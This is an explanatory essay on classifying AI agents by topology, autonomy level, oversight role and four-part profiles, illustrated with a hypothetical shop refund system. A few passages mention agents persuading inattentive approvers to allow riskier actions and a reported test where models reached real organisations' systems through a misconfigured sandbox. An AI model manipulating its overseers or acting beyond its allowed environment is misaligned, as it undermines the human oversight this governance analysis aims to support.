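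Researchers also classify topologies differently. *ST-EVO* (2026) lists non-interactive systems, chains, trees, stars and general graphs, which can represent any of the others. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) uses an earlier list of layered, centralised, decentralised and shared-message-pool systems. Kim and colleagues have no separate class for chains, so Version 1 fits ST-EVO's list better than theirs. Classes with similar names can also cover different methods. ST-EVO counts the LLM-Debate method as non-interactive, whereas Kim and colleagues treat debate among agents as the defining activity of a decentralised team.

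### Topologies that form at run time

Kim and colleagues chose each team's topology before the team started work. The topologies of Versions 1 to 3 of the refund system are also fixed in advance, but Version 4's is not. Neither the single-agent class nor the centralised class describes Version 4 as a whole, because it is a single-agent system when its lead agent creates no subagents and a centralised team with three links when the lead creates three.

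Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, have a better term for this, "hybrid", which they use for a system that sends simple tasks to one agent and complex tasks to several. Kim and colleagues use the same word for a team with both an orchestrator and links between workers, which Version 4 does not have. A buyer who saw "hybrid" on a specification would need to ask which meaning the vendor intended.

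*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) already distinguished fixed teams, where the designer sets the number of agents, from teams that can change that number while running. Since then, according to *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers have moved from fixed topologies to ones that software optimises for a whole set of tasks, and then to ones it chooses for each query.

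*DyTopo* (2026) goes further and changes the connections in every round. Each agent describes what information it needs and what it can offer, and the software links agents whose descriptions match. This method did better than fixed and random topologies on programming and mathematics problems, but a misleading description can cause the software to send information to the wrong agent. Choosing connections at run time also takes time and tokens. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) points out that many methods search for a new topology from scratch for each query before the agents begin the task.

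For a system like Version 4, a profile can record the rules for how the topology grows instead of a single shape. The lead can add subagents, which report only to the lead and cannot create other subagents, so the system is always either a single agent or a hub. If subagents could create their own subagents, the system could become a tree of any depth, and the shop would find it much harder to estimate costs or trace a mistaken refund.

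The shop could also set a maximum number of subagents and test the system at every size up to that limit. Kim and colleagues' results would help it judge the individual arrangements, but not how well the lead chooses among them. To test that choice, the shop could run the same complaints with the number of subagents fixed at zero, one, two and three, and compare the results with those it gets when the lead chooses the number.

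## Five levels of autonomy defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by what the user, such as a shop clerk, can do while the agents work. From least to most autonomy, the user's roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A topology, by contrast, records how the agents are connected.

The role names are easy to misread because they describe the user, not the agent. The user is a "collaborator" at level 2 and a "consultant" at level 3, where the agent consults the user. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* presents this scale alongside an older one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead. On that scale, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, where it works only when a person invokes it, and a "collaborator" at level 3. Because the two scales use these names in opposite order, a buyer who reads "level 3" in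 a brochure needs to ask which scale the vendor used.

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues explain the levels with a single example, changing only the user's role. The agent shares a computer with its user and can operate the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level and role | Who plans | What the user can do | What the agent does when blocked |
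|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Do the research and call on the agent for search terms, summaries or code | Pauses and leaves the decision to the user |
| 2. Collaborator | Both, starting from the agent's draft | Edit the plan, share out the tasks, take over at any time | Reports that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides whether to get it |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, after hearing the user's comments | Comment, request changes, pause the work | Asks for what only the user has, such as a login |
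| 4. Approver | The agent | Set conditions for approval in advance, then approve, reject or supply a login | Asks for the login or key, and works around the problem if the user has none |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Read a log and switch everything off | Tries other solutions or changes its approach |

Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in whether the user can do the work directly. A collaborator (Level 2) can rewrite the agent's paragraphs or take over a search that has started to loop, while a consultant (Level 3) can only tell the agent what to change and wait for it to do so.

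Level 4 is closer to level 3 than it looks, because agents at both levels stop to ask the user questions. Before writing the final report, the level 3 agent might ask what kind of document the user needs. The level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user only to approve it, offering other formats if the user says no. It also shows its research plan, but only for information.

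The best level depends on the task. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and level 2 where people want to keep practising a skill. Level 4 suits work with many small, fairly low-risk decisions. They are more doubtful about level 5, but say it may be justified in a sealed test environment or where human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse.

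They also placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4, as of June 2025.

### Autonomy as a design choice

The example supports the essay's main claim that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy doesn't simply increase as models improve. The model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for comments at regular intervals, or let a weak agent run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

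Autonomy can also vary independently of action scope. Feng and colleagues contrast their unsupervised calculator agent with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The second agent has a larger action scope but less autonomy. A regulator could restrict either agent by removing tools or requiring more supervision.

The claim is convincing for permission, since any developer can add an approval step to a strong agent. Raising a weak agent's autonomy is harder, because removing the approvals gives it the freedom of level 5 without the ability to solve its own problems. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and argue only that the two can vary separately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* objects, more practically, that neither their essay nor the surrounding literature explains systematically which changes to a system's architecture would move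 it along either dimension.

### When the user is another AI

The user, meaning whoever makes the initial request, can also be an AI. In Feng and colleagues' example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The person is the user of the chatbot, which is in turn the user of the medical agent. If the medical agent replies with a question, the chatbot is still its user, because the chatbot made the first request.

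An approver therefore doesn't have to be a person. Suppose the shop changed Version 4 of the refund system so that subagents needed the lead agent's approval before paying. Each subagent would now be at level 4, with the lead as its approver, but no person would see a payment before it was made. A vendor could truthfully describe such agents as "level 4, with approval", so the shop should ask who gives the approval.

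*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, points out that the person who works with an AI may not have chosen its autonomy level and may not be the one who answers for the consequences. For example, the shop's management, not the refund clerk, decided how many approvals to require, and a customer who is wrongly refused a refund loses the money.

### Autonomy certificates and how to test for them

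Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, should issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would run private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it.

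The essay describes several uses for certificates. Testers could focus on long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, and on how agents ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3. Developers could avoid unworkable teams, such as a group of level 1 agents all waiting for instructions. The essay also rightly warns against treating the level as a measure of risk. An agent that can earn money by itself at level 5 is about as risky as one that can do so at level 4 once its user clicks "approve".

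A certifier would need a way to measure the level. Existing benchmarks mostly record whether an agent completes a task alone, so Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI stands by to help. The tester first fixes a success threshold, T, and then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the helper approves and rejects actions, as a level 4 user would, and the agent tries again.
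3. If it still falls short, the helper also gives advice and preferences, as at level 3. The help increases each round until the agent reaches T.
4. The tester reads the record of the help and assigns the matching level.

An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so the tester can save money by starting at the level that seems most likely and moving up or down from there.

The procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, so the measured level depends on the agent's capability. In a hypothetical example, two agents run on the same software with the same instructions, but one uses an older model and the other a newer one. T is 90%.

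| Help in this round | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 93% |
| Approvals and rejections | 84% | Not needed |
| Advice and preferences | 92% | Not needed |
| Measured level | 3 | 5 |

The developer made the same design choices for both agents, yet their levels differ by two. The levels also depend on the threshold T. Setting it to 80% would move the older model up to level 4 without any change to the model.

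Another problem is that the test measures how much help an agent needs, while a certificate is supposed to set an upper limit on how independently the agent behaves. The older model needs advice to succeed 92% of the time, but the result doesn't show that it waits for advice. When nobody is there, it may carry on alone and fail in 28% of cases, which is the behaviour a certifier would most want to catch. Feng and colleagues write both that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests and that it should find the involvement the agent needs. A certifier could record the two separately, by counting how often the agent stops to ask and checking whether it continues without a reply.

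The procedure does detect approval steps that the software enforces. Version 3 of the refund system cannot use any tool without the clerk's approval, so it would fail the first round however good its model was. Feng and colleagues describe the whole evaluation as a sketch and do not report testing it.

### Version 3 and the frequency of approval

If the shop is the user and the clerk acts for it, the published criteria place the refund versions roughly as follows:

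| Version | What the clerk does | Closest level | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 5 | It has no log or off switch, and its plan comes from the developer |
| 2 | Approves each payment | 4 | Its plan comes from the developer |
| 3 | Approves every tool call | 4 by role, 1 by frequency | The clerk approves everything but plans nothing |
| 4 | Reads a log and can stop the system | 5 | Very little |

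Version 3 is difficult to classify. Its model plans the work and its clerk only says yes or no, which makes the clerk an approver, the user's role at level 4. But a level 4 agent is supposed to contact its user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and Version 3 asks before looking up an order. Feng and colleagues list "invocation or approval before actions" among the controls that a level 1 agent must have, which matches their view that such an agent has low autonomy. Yet level 1 doesn't fit either, because its user, an operator, also does the planning.

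The assisted evaluation would not distinguish version 2 from version 3. Both would fail without help and could succeed once the helper approved their actions, so both would come out at level 4.

The scale assumes that a user who gives up planning also steps in less often, but this is not true of Version 3. With 200 complaints a day and 30 seconds for each approval, Version 2 takes at most 1 hour 40 minutes of a clerk's time a day, while Version 3, with up to ten approvals per complaint, can take 16 hours 40 minutes. A single level does not show this difference, but a profile that recorded the clerk's role and the number of approvals separately would.

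The definition of the user as whoever makes the initial request suggests that the customer is the user. In that case, the result changes again. Customers cannot approve anything in any version, but in Versions 3 and 4 the agents have a tool for writing to them. An agent that uses it to ask for a photograph or a preference is consulting its user, much as a level 3 agent does.

### Approvals without attention

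A clerk could also get through Version 3's 2,000 daily approvals in 1 hour 40 minutes by spending three seconds on each. The system's level would stay the same, but the approvals would be worth very little.

Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping" and leave it as an open question for level 4. They also worry that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, and they point out that an agent that asks only about consequential actions must first recognise them. A €20 refund looks harmless on its own, but not when it is one of a hundred to the same address.

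Research on older kinds of automation suggests that the problem will not disappear as agents improve. *From Here to Autonomy*, a 2017 paper by Endsley, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what is going on as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, and are less likely to take over successfully when they must. Levels 4 and 5 by definition turn the user from an active controller into a passive monitor, a change that *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns against, especially when others still hold the person responsible for the outcome.

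Users who approve fewer actions get less practice at judging them. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, describes this problem in cars. Drivers who let the automation handle minor hazards get less practice, but still have to take over at a moment's notice in the most serious situations. If the shop let Version 3 settle easy complaints alone and sent the clerk only suspicious ones, the clerk would have more time for each but less experience of ordinary claims. The shop could also send the clerk a few routine cases to keep them in practice.

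How carefully people really review an agent's actions is a matter for measurement, and records of coding agents in use provide some evidence.

### One system at several levels

Users may also change roles during a task. Someone might edit a coding agent's plan line by line, then switch on automatic approval and leave the agent to run unattended. The AI Agent Index gave most products a range of levels partly for this reason.

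Some systems are designed to run at more than one level of autonomy. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) presents a multi-agent system for mines in which each agent has three possible settings. The agent can suggest an action and leave the decision to a human dispatcher, act once the dispatcher approves, or take a limited set of reversible actions alone. The mine can choose a different setting for each agent and each class of situation, so the whole system has no single level. Dangerous or irreversible actions always go to the dispatcher, but in the current prototype only the settings guarantee this. A separate layer of safety rules is planned but not yet built.

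Engineers were defining levels of automation as early as 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with four, one for each function a person or machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The designer chooses a level for each function separately, and judges each choice mainly by its effect on people, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of errors are secondary criteria.

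Considering the four functions separately makes it easier to tell Versions 2 and 3 apart. Both analyse complaints automatically and need the clerk before money moves, but they acquire information differently. Version 2 fetches the order without asking, while Version 3 needs permission. With the functions separated, an obvious improvement to Version 3 is to drop the approvals for lookups and keep them for payments and messages.

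The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further and advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many military studies of such levels and found them unhelpful for design, and even counterproductive. It gave several reasons:

- Levels draw attention to the computer, when the results depend on how people and computers work together.
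- They suggest that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission. In fact, a drone might navigate by itself while a person selects its targets, which puts it at two levels at once.
- Military planners had turned the levels into a roadmap, with each level as a milestone. Programmes then aimed for more sophisticated machines instead of useful capabilities, and needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

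The board blamed the roadmaps on a misreading of Sheridan's early work, which was meant to provide words for describing who was doing what at a given moment. Sheridan apparently agreed, as Canellas and Haga (2020) quote a 2018 article in which he wrote that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation".

The board recommended examining each design from three angles instead of using levels. The first is the chain of command, because the operator of one vehicle and the commander of a mission need different kinds of help. The second is the timeline, since people and computers may swap tasks between take-off, the main mission and landing. The third is a set of trade-offs, such as the one between performing best in expected conditions and coping with unexpected ones.

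Feng and colleagues avoid part of this criticism. Their levels describe the user's involvement, so they account for the relationship between person and machine, and they insist that a higher level is not a better one. But the objection that several levels can apply at once holds in full for their scheme. In the modified Version 3, the clerk would be an observer while the model looked things up and an approver when it tried to make a payment.

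### The case for keeping levels

Researchers were still divided over levels of automation in 2018, when a journal published a special issue on models of human-automation interaction. By Kaber's account, Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, and Naikar objected that they describe who does a task, not who could do it if circumstances changed. Wickens and Endsley wanted to keep levels and improve them. The evidence on how operators respond is also disputed. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that existing models may not describe how people behave in complex systems, where predictions often fail to match observations.

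The best defense of levels starts from Cummings's concession. Buyers and regulators need to classify agents rather than design them, and a short scale has advantages for that. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, cites the driving automation levels of SAE, an engineering association, as proof that a scale can be a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is at stake. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. A company with hundreds of agents can apply a rule such as "anything at level 4 or above needs a review" without studying each agent's architecture.

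An autonomy certificate states the maximum level at which an agent can operate, so an agent that moves between levels 1 and 4 could hold a level 4 certificate. The certificate would not show how the agent normally runs, but a regulator worried about the worst case might accept that.

Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, offers a compromise that keeps the scale but applies it to each function separately and lets the level for a task change as needs change. This answers the board's complaint about multiple levels, but a system is then described by a profile of levels instead of a single one. The shop would have to state one level for looking up orders, another for contacting customers and a third for paying them.

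The driving levels became a standard, but they are an awkward precedent. Kaber notes that the version current in 2019 did not address safety issues, and Sheridan considered a US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles a key example of levels that did not suit their context.

### Finer descriptions and explicit rules

Later frameworks still use levels but specify the person's role in more detail. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which people help agents and classifies that help along three dimensions.

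The first is its type. People can evaluate the agent's work, correct it directly, guide the agent with instructions or demonstrations, or influence it implicitly when the agent draws conclusions from their behaviour. Evaluations are easy to collect but contain little information about what to improve, while corrections are more informative and take more effort.

Feedback also varies in granularity, and may cover a whole result or only one part, such as a paragraph or a single action. Detailed feedback locates errors precisely but can wear people out.

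Timing is the third dimension. Instructions before the task can prevent serious mistakes, interventions during the task let the agent adapt, and comments afterwards don't interrupt anyone but come too late to change the result.

These dimensions separate several things that the five roles combine. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is largely one of type, since a consultant gives guidance and an approver gives evaluations. An approver who sets conditions beforehand also gives guidance, but at a different time. For the refund versions, the description might look like this:

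| Version | Type of feedback | Granularity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | Yes or no | One decision per refund | During the task, before payment |
| 3 | Yes or no | Every tool call | During the task, before each step |
| 4 | None, apart from stopping the system | The whole run | During the task |

The clerk in version 3 can give the simplest type of feedback at the finest granularity because neither the type nor the granularity determines the other.

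*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) instead derives five levels from four kinds of authority an agent can have: to carry out a task, to divide it into parts, to start it, and to change how the people and agents work together. The same agent can have different levels for different tasks. Versions 1 and 4 both run without approvals, but by this account Version 4's lead agent has the authority to divide the work and no part of Version 1 does.

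Other researchers have written decision rules to make classification more consistent. *Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of 87 studies, separates how people interact with a system from its autonomy, and defines four levels of autonomy. An advisory system only makes suggestions. In guided execution, the system needs the user's explicit confirmation for consequential steps. In delegated execution, the user sets limits and supervises the outcome but may not approve every intermediate action. High-autonomy systems coordinate several agents through long sequences of actions with little intervention.

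The rules correctly classify Version 3 as an agentic workflow with guided execution, since a complex system can still have low autonomy if the user controls what it carries out. Version 2 is closer to the boundary between guided and delegated execution. Its clerk confirms the consequential step, which suggests guided execution, but does not approve every intermediate action, which is also true of delegated execution. The top level has a different flaw, because it includes the number of agents in a scale of autonomy. A single unsupervised agent with access to the shop's bank account would seem to rank below a team that does the same job.

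The review's lead author classified a set of example systems, and the co-authors then checked the results. This shows that people who helped write the rules can agree on how to apply them. A better test, which the review recommends, would have two people who had no part in writing the rules classify the same systems independently.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose rules for choosing a level as well as for recognising one. All six authors work at ExxonMobil, where reviewers have to approve many different AI projects. They credit Feng and colleagues with a clear account of human roles but object that it gives no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what would happen if it failed. Their own framework rates capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5:

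| Permission | What the agent may do | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out single tasks when called | "Hands on" |
| A2 | Give advice | "Instructions on" |
| A3 | Act, if a person approves, the action is reversible or there is a safeguard | "Eyes on" |
| A4 | Pursue a goal without approval of each step | "Mind on" |
| A5 | Run operations within a set policy | "Mind off" |

A reviewer first rates the agent's capability, and the agent's permission level can be no higher than that rating. If the risk is unacceptable at that level, the reviewer moves down until it is acceptable. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a new design. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

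Reversibility is a useful addition to the five levels because agents with identical approval settings may differ in it. A coding agent's changes to a file can be undone, but a command to a chemical plant often cannot. A refund is somewhere in between, because the shop can ask for the money back but may not get it.

The cap on permission is harder to defend. A simple agent like Feng and colleagues' calculator example might rate only C1, which would limit it to A1. At A1, an agent acts only when a person calls it, so the calculator agent could not run in the background all day, even though it could do little harm by doing so. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table of maximum levels does not allow this. The table would need a separate entry for action scope so that a reviewer could let a simple agent work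 alone when it has no access to anything dangerous.

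## Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-part profiles of agents

A reviewer deciding whether an agent may work alone needs to know what it can affect as well as how freely it acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score the two separately. They compared seven definitions of AI agents from computer science, published between 1995 and 2024, and arrived at four properties that come in degrees:

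- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it, which is close to action scope.
- Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can form or pursue.
- Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well.

An agent gets a score from 0 to 5 on each, and the four scores make up its "agentic profile".

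### An autonomy scale adapted from cars

For autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the levels in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The middle column below draws on *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE levels:

| Level | Driving | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person drives | The system acts only as its principal dictates |
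| 1 | The car helps with steering or speed | It does one task alone, and the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | The car helps with both, but the person is still driving | It does a range of tasks, and the principal stays ready to take over |
| 3 | The car drives, but a person must take over when prompted, to keep the trip safe | It does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical decisions |
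| 4 | The car drives, and may need a person to reach some destinations but not for safety | It does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| 5 | The car can drive itself anywhere | It does all tasks without oversight |

The "principal" is the person or group that directs the agent, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that another AI system could do so.

The two scales match least well at level 3. A level 3 car needs a person only as a backup, whereas an A.3 agent depends on a person for its most important decisions. Someone who knows the car levels would expect an A.3 agent to be more independent than it is.

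The scales also differ in that the SAE levels divide up one task, driving, with known parts such as steering and braking, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count tasks. A.3 requires "the majority" of them, but an assistant that accepts any request has no complete list of tasks, so nobody can say what a majority would be.

Two rules in the SAE document would have been worth keeping. SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, so the same car can be at different levels on different trips. It also defines the levels by the role the design gives each party, regardless of how well they perform it. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

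Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe what a system "can" do, but it is unclear whether they mean what it is able to do or what it is allowed to do. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, another taxonomy of agents, separates capability, permissions and behaviour because they often differ. An agent may be able to rewrite its own configuration but have neither permission nor occasion to do so.

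### The efficacy matrix

An agent's efficacy depends on how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output, make decisions or take action. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on tangible objects, and the results may be irreversible.

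| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained: few actions, or small local effects | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate: substantial, lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive: close to full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Below the top row, the matrix is a simple sum. If the three degrees of impact count as 1 to 3 and the three environments also count as 1 to 3, then

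efficacy level = impact + environment − 1

One step in impact therefore counts as much as one step in environment. A program with near-total control of a simulated city and a robot that can only push open a door both get E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as rough guides and accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. They also suggest adding the speed, scale and reversibility of an agent's actions.

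Impact could be measured by "empowerment", a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would set the boundaries between the three degrees of impact at 0.33 and 0.67.

A more serious gap for LLM agents is that the matrix has no column for software that acts on real computer systems by itself, which includes many of the tools that make these agents useful and risky. When Version 4 of the refund system pays a customer, the environment is not mediated, because no person comes between the agent and the payment, but the agent doesn't touch a tangible object either.

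### Goals and range

The other two scales have no matrix behind them:

| Level | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | One goal that takes a complicated sequence of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | A complex goal broken into fairly direct subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
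| 4 | Many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order | Most domains of human thinking |
| 5 | Goals of the agent's own making, without limit | Every cognitive task a person can do |

Goal complexity refers to the structure of a goal more than to the difficulty of reaching it. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has the single goal of winning and scores only GC.2, even though Go has more possible variations than the universe has atoms.

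Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by the number of steps in a plan, compared with what a person would need for a similar task. They also link the levels to classes of computing problems, but this is less helpful because GC.3 and GC.4 share a class. They match GC.1 with P, the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows moderately with their size, and both GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, the problems whose solutions it can check that quickly.

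### Four older systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems that were already available in early 2025. Their profiles are now examples of the method and say little about current products:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
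| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy level but are two levels apart on each of the other dimensions. Autonomy scores alone would not distinguish a program that only plays Go from an assistant that can operate a web browser.

The profiles also don't produce a single ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and the Waymo car scores higher than AlphaGo on all four. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher on at least one dimension. Adding up the scores would put the Waymo car just above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 14 to 13, and hide that the car can only drive.

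Some of the scores are debatable. AlphaGo gets E.1 because the rules of Go constrain it, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also credit it with complete mastery of its small domain, which could justify E.3. They give ChatGPT-3.5 GC.3, the level for breaking a complex goal into subgoals, but say it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals.

### A profile of Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a useful test of the profiles on a current product. The scores here come from an independent reading of OpenAI's documentation, using the published criteria.

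According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, when Codex runs on a developer's own computer, a sandbox limits what it can touch and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in the project folder and run routine commands there, but it has no network access.

Codex gets A.3 for autonomy in this mode because it does most of the work alone, but a person keeps some critical decisions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that a connected tool's action always needs approval if it is marked as destructive by the tool.

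E.3 best fits the agent's efficacy. The agent makes substantial, lasting changes to real files, so its impact is intermediate. With the network off, those changes mostly reach the outside world when a person uses or releases the code, so "mediated" is the closest column.

Goal complexity is harder to score from documentation. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* lists features for planning and running several agents, which suggests GC.4. But these features show only that Codex can attempt work with many subgoals, so a cautious assessor might assign GC.3.

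Codex could be rated G.2 for generality because it is a programming tool. But Staufer and colleagues counted Claude Code as general-purpose because it can do many other tasks by writing code, and by the same argument Codex is G.3.

The result is A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3, the same profile as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Coding agents have improved enormously since that model came out in 2024, so the levels must be too broad to show the difference. That may not matter to a regulator if the same precautions suit both systems, but the profiles wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

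The profile also applies only to the default mode. In read-only mode, Codex needs approval to edit files or run commands, so its autonomy is closer to A.2. A third mode removes the limits on files and the network, which could raise efficacy to E.4 if direct action on real systems counts as physical. An assessor following SAE's rule would score whichever mode is in use, so Codex would have several profiles.

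For its own staff, OpenAI prohibits the unrestricted mode, allows connections to expected destinations and sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer. The autonomy scale doesn't make clear whether an automatic approval counts as oversight by the principal.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that an agent's profile changes with its tools, settings and deployment, and they recommend reassessing it regularly. A profile may also be wrong because the environment differs from its description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An assessor relying on those instructions would have used the "simulated" column of the efficacy matrix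 and scored the models too low.

### Matching controls to each property

Some regulation sorts AI systems by overall risk, and some sets rules for a particular sector. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think both would benefit from profiles, because each property calls for a different kind of control:

| Property | What it helps to set | At a low level | At a high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Human oversight | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent |
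| Efficacy | Safeguards | Basic controls in a contained environment | Comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments |
| Goal complexity | Verification | Comparison of results with instructions or human work | Specialised methods for checking work that people cannot easily judge |
| Generality | Scope of the rules | Rules for one domain | Rules that cover several sectors |

A document summariser has a simple goal, so a tester can compare its summaries with human-written ones. That method fails for an agent pursuing a long plan with competing aims. For such agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using layered evaluation or examining the model's internal workings.

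Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy (A.5) undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned with human intentions. Separate scores are useful for stating a rule like this, because it refers to both autonomy and efficacy and a single level could not express it.

### Levels without a test

Such rules would depend on different assessors reaching the same scores, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel provide no measurement procedure. They acknowledge that choosing and validating metrics remains a major task.

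The September 2026 compendium by Lassiter and Bent includes the scales for autonomy, goal complexity and generality, but not the efficacy matrix. They object that the generality levels depend on "mastery", which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define. Researchers who study human learning usually judge mastery by how accurately someone performs and how often they repeat that performance. Lassiter and Bent propose adapting this approach for agents. An agent that handles 85% of refund complaints correctly would then have mastered the task if the threshold were 80%, but not if it were 90%.

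Lassiter and Bent also write that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and name Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as an example. This isn't quite fair, since the scale uses no benchmarks, but the criticism applies to its wording. If a level depends on how many tasks a system can perform, a better model may raise the level even though the user approves the same actions as before. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their definitions, which are based on the user's role.

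The compendium's human intervention rate would help assess autonomy. It is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct something. A related measure counts interventions per step. In Versions 2 and 3 of the refund system, the clerk intervenes in every case that ends in a payment, so the intervention rate for those cases is 100% in both. If Version 2 takes four steps, it has 0.25 interventions per step, while Version 3 has 1, so only the per-step measure captures the difference in the clerk's workload.

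Staufer and colleagues also made the four properties testable, by setting a minimum for each when they selected products for the AI Agent Index. Their rule about three tool calls was part of the test for goal complexity. The rule is easy to check, but it cannot separate GC.3 from GC.4 because it only sets a minimum. They also treated A.3 as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The match is loose because a level 2 user shares the planning and the work, whereas an A.3 agent needs its principal only for critical decisions.

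### Scores that rise together

The four scores may not vary independently. In the four published profiles, no system has higher efficacy than another but lower goal complexity. Four hand-picked systems cannot establish a pattern, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give reasons to expect one. They write that better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity. A new model could therefore raise several scores at once.

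Researchers can vary one property alone in invented scenarios. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experiment on how people assign causes to events involving AI, varied an agent's autonomy and left its efficacy, goal complexity and generality unchanged. But this doesn't show that real products differ in only one property.

The definitions also connect autonomy and efficacy. If the shop removed the clerk from Version 3, autonomy would rise, while goal complexity and generality would stay the same. Efficacy would rise too, because a person would no longer mediate between the model and the payment. Any approval step can lower both scores, so a regulator who added them would count the effect of the same person's approval twice.

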